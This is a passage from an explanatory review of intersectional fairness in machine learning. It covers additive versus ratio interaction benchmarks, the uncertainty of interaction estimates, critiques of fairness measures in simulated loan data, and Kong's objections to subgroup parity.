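A gap between Black women and White men may be no more than a race gap plus a sex gap. The additive benchmark is the rate we would expect for Black women if the difference between men and women were the same for both races:

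benchmark = rate for White women + rate for Black men − rate for White men.

The interaction is the actual rate minus the benchmark. It equals Kanubala and Valera's formula, given earlier, which came to zero for model A.

In the bar exam data from Ghosh and colleagues, the true positive rates were 98.51% for White men, 99.62% for White women, 93.47% for Black men and 96.13% for Black women. The benchmark for Black women is 99.62 + 93.47 − 98.51, or 94.58%. Their actual rate is about 1.6 points higher, so on this scale the combination of race and sex slightly favours them.

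Comparing error rates as ratios gives the opposite answer. Among White graduates, the women's error rate is about a quarter of the men's (0.38% and 1.49%). If the same ratio held among Black graduates, the women's rate would be about 1.7%, but it is 3.87%. The difference between the sexes is larger among Black graduates in percentage points (2.7 compared with 1.1) but smaller as a proportion of the men's rate (41% compared with 74%). Anyone who reports an interaction therefore needs to say whether they measured it as a difference or a ratio.

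Interactions are also harder to measure than gaps, because the sampling errors of four groups contribute:

standard error = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄²),

where each σ is the standard error of one group's rate. For Black women in model A, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, even though the gap between them and White men is beyond doubt. For Native American women, the benchmark is 68 + 60 − 80, or 48%, and the measured rate is 40%. The interaction of −8 points has a margin of about 31 points, so the data can't show whether their disadvantage exceeds the sum of the two separate ones. Structured regression can include interactions too, but it keeps one only when the data support it.

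### What intersectional fairness measures respond to

Kanubala and Valera used their simulated loan decisions to test whether common fairness measures detect an interaction of this kind. They generated five datasets of 10,000 people each, and in each one chose how strongly gender, race and their combination affected the decision:

| Dataset | Gender | Race | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
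| Single-axis | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

They then applied four measures to the decisions: one based on the ratio of the lowest group's rate to the highest, two from the differential fairness family, and the size-weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues. Of the four biased datasets, the single-axis dataset had the lowest values, followed by the intersectional, multiple and compounded ones. From this ranking, they concluded that the measures respond more strongly to disadvantages that add up.

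The order is weaker evidence about the measures than it seems. All four measures depend only on the groups' rates and sizes, so a higher value for the multiple dataset mainly means that the groups' rates were further apart there. The coefficients don't guarantee equal gaps, and different coefficients could have reversed the order. The researchers also generated each dataset only once and rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 across the five datasets. Rescaling sets the lowest value to zero, so the rescaled values can't show whether the measures are close to zero when there is no bias.

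A second experiment supports the more modest conclusion that separate effects and an interaction can produce the same value. All four measures rose steadily when the researchers gradually strengthened either one. An auditor who wants to know which kind of bias is present therefore has to calculate the interaction separately.

Their definition of purely intersectional discrimination is also very narrow, because it requires no overall gap by gender or by race. The gerrymandering example, where a model selects only Black men and White women, meets this definition, but an employer that rejects only Black women does not, because those rejections also lower the overall selection rates for women and for Black people. They class this case as "compounded", although it is close to the one Crenshaw used to introduce intersectionality. The simulated intersectional dataset has the same problem, since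 its combination term affects only people who are both Black and female.

### Whether the same patterns predict income for Black women

A model could also do badly for Black women because education, occupation and the other features relate to income differently for them than for other groups. The cross-group training experiment by Wang and colleagues is evidence against this explanation. Models trained on any one of the four groups ranked Black women about equally well on ACSIncome, with an AUC of 75% to 77%, but not on the commuting task.

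This fits the finding by Pfohl and colleagues that race and ethnicity add little to the other features when predicting income. Both results suggest that a gap for Black women on ACSIncome is unlikely to come mainly from an unusual relationship between their features and incomes.

The AUC doesn't measure differences in level. Suppose employers paid Black women 10% less than White men in every occupation. A model trained on White men would still rank Black women in roughly the right order, so the AUC would barely change, even though the model's scores for them would be too high. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out such differences. They add that they make no claims about social causes, and that a mathematical pattern in data doesn't imply the same structure in society.

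### Splitting groups forever or stopping arbitrarily

Some critics think comparing rates between ever finer groups is the wrong approach altogether. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, makes three objections to defining intersectional fairness as parity between subgroups.

Kong argues that intersectionality concerns systems of oppression, such as racism and sexism, more than combinations of attributes. When face recognition fails for Black women, comparing error rates shows who is affected but not why. Kong traces the failure to training images that mostly show White people and men, and attributes that imbalance to the working conditions of the people who collect the images and the lack of diversity among engineers.

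Another problem is deciding where to stop dividing people into groups. If fairness requires parity between all possible subgroups, the splitting continues until each group is a single person. Just 30 yes-or-no attributes produce more than a billion groups. If researchers stop earlier, they have to choose which groups count, and Kong argues that critics can always call the choice arbitrary. That would repeat the problem of fairness gerrymandering, in which a model looks fair only because of the groups someone chose to check.

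Kong illustrates this with a hiring model trained on a company's past employees. Suppose that Asian men with work visas and degrees from the East Coast did well there, while Asian men with US citizenship and degrees from the West Coast did not. The model would learn to favor the first group. It isn't obvious whether the second group needs protection or the difference is a coincidence, and parity between subgroups offers no way to decide.

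When to stop considering further intersections remains an open problem. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) notes that the method of Kearns and colleagues leaves this unclear. It gives the example of a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, which makes 2,520 combinations.

The simplest reply is to define groups only by attributes that the law protects. Kong answers that the law can lag behind, since protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is relatively recent.

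A more common reply is to stop subdividing when groups become too small. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) proposes a training method that counts only single-attribute groups and "active" subgroups, meaning those with enough records, because equal rates in a handful of records don't guarantee equal rates in the population. Kong objects that a group may be small in the data because of the oppression that fairness research is meant to address. Some groups don't appear in the data at all. Airport body scanners, for example, make the operator choose "male" or "female", so nobody can calculate whether "nonbinary" is a statistically relevant category. The ACS sex variable is also limited to those two options.

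The statistical argument is right about what researchers can verify, but a group too small to measure may still be treated unfairly. The minimum standard of Himmelreich and colleagues handles such groups better because it gives them an uncertain result instead of leaving them out. But someone still has to decide which groups to assess, and their example for Europe has 2,592 groups even without including age.

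Wang and colleagues respond more directly to the worry that groups could be split endlessly. They want knowledge of the context to guide the choice of groups, as it did when Crenshaw considered race and sex. A choice with a stated reason isn't arbitrary, and it gives critics something specific to dispute, such as whether an audit of lending in California should include Hispanic origin.

The dilemma is also a bigger problem for claims that a model is fair to all intersectional groups, because they require a complete list of groups, which nobody has. A researcher needs only two groups to show that a model misses high-earning Black women more often than high-earning White men. Leaving out disability or religion doesn't make that finding false, though it may hide larger disparities.

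Kong's remaining objection is that parity doesn't guarantee fairness. Suppose 30 White men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, a field where Black women are severely underrepresented. Admitting a third of each group would bring in 10 White men and 1 Black woman, which preserves the imbalance. Kong argues that a higher admission rate for Black women could be fairer. A gap in selection rates can therefore be part of a remedy, so its size alone doesn't show whether it is unjust.

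Kong (2025) extends this criticism to the whole field in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, arguing that most fairness research implicitly assumes that fairness means distributing benefits equally. Himmelreich and colleagues' minimum standard does not demand equality, but it still concerns how a model distributes its errors. In *Challenging “Subgroup Fairness”*, Decker, Wegner and Leicht-Scholten move further from comparing groups by proposing an approach based on personas, because protected attributes force people's identities into fixed categories.

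Kong accepts that removing gaps between intersectional groups is a step forward, but objects to treating parity as the whole of fairness. That objection is not a reason to stop measuring the gaps.

### What Folktables results can and can't show

Ding and colleagues offer Folktables for comparing methods, not for measuring inequality in society. They list uses such as testing claims about prediction methods, studying how fairness criteria relate, and checking whether methods work in new settings. They also note that the data cover only the United States.

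If a model's true positive rate is 15 points lower for Black people, that gap describes one model's errors at one income threshold. It doesn't mean that Black people earn 15% less, or that employers discriminate by that amount. To study pay discrimination, researchers would use incomes in dollars, apply the survey weights, and compare people doing similar work. They would also have to consider whether discrimination had affected which jobs those people held.

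Even as a description of a model, the gap doesn't show who would be harmed, because that depends on how the predictions are used. If a bank used them to approve loans, people wrongly predicted to have a low income would lose out. If a charity used them to offer free financial advice to people on low incomes, the same error could bring someone help they didn't need, and the harmful error would be predicting a high income for someone whose income was low. Wang and colleagues face this problem in their commuting task, which treats a journey of more than 20 minutes as the desirable outcome. They admit that this makes sense only in a contrived case, such as an employer paying a travel allowance.

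Pfohl and colleagues likewise stress that fairness depends on how decisions based on the model affect people. In arguing against expecting equal performance, they assume that accurate predictions serve each group's interests. That assumption could fail in lending if a bank relied on recorded income and underpaid workers were more likely to repay than their incomes suggested. The census file contains no loans or repayments, so it can't be used to test this.
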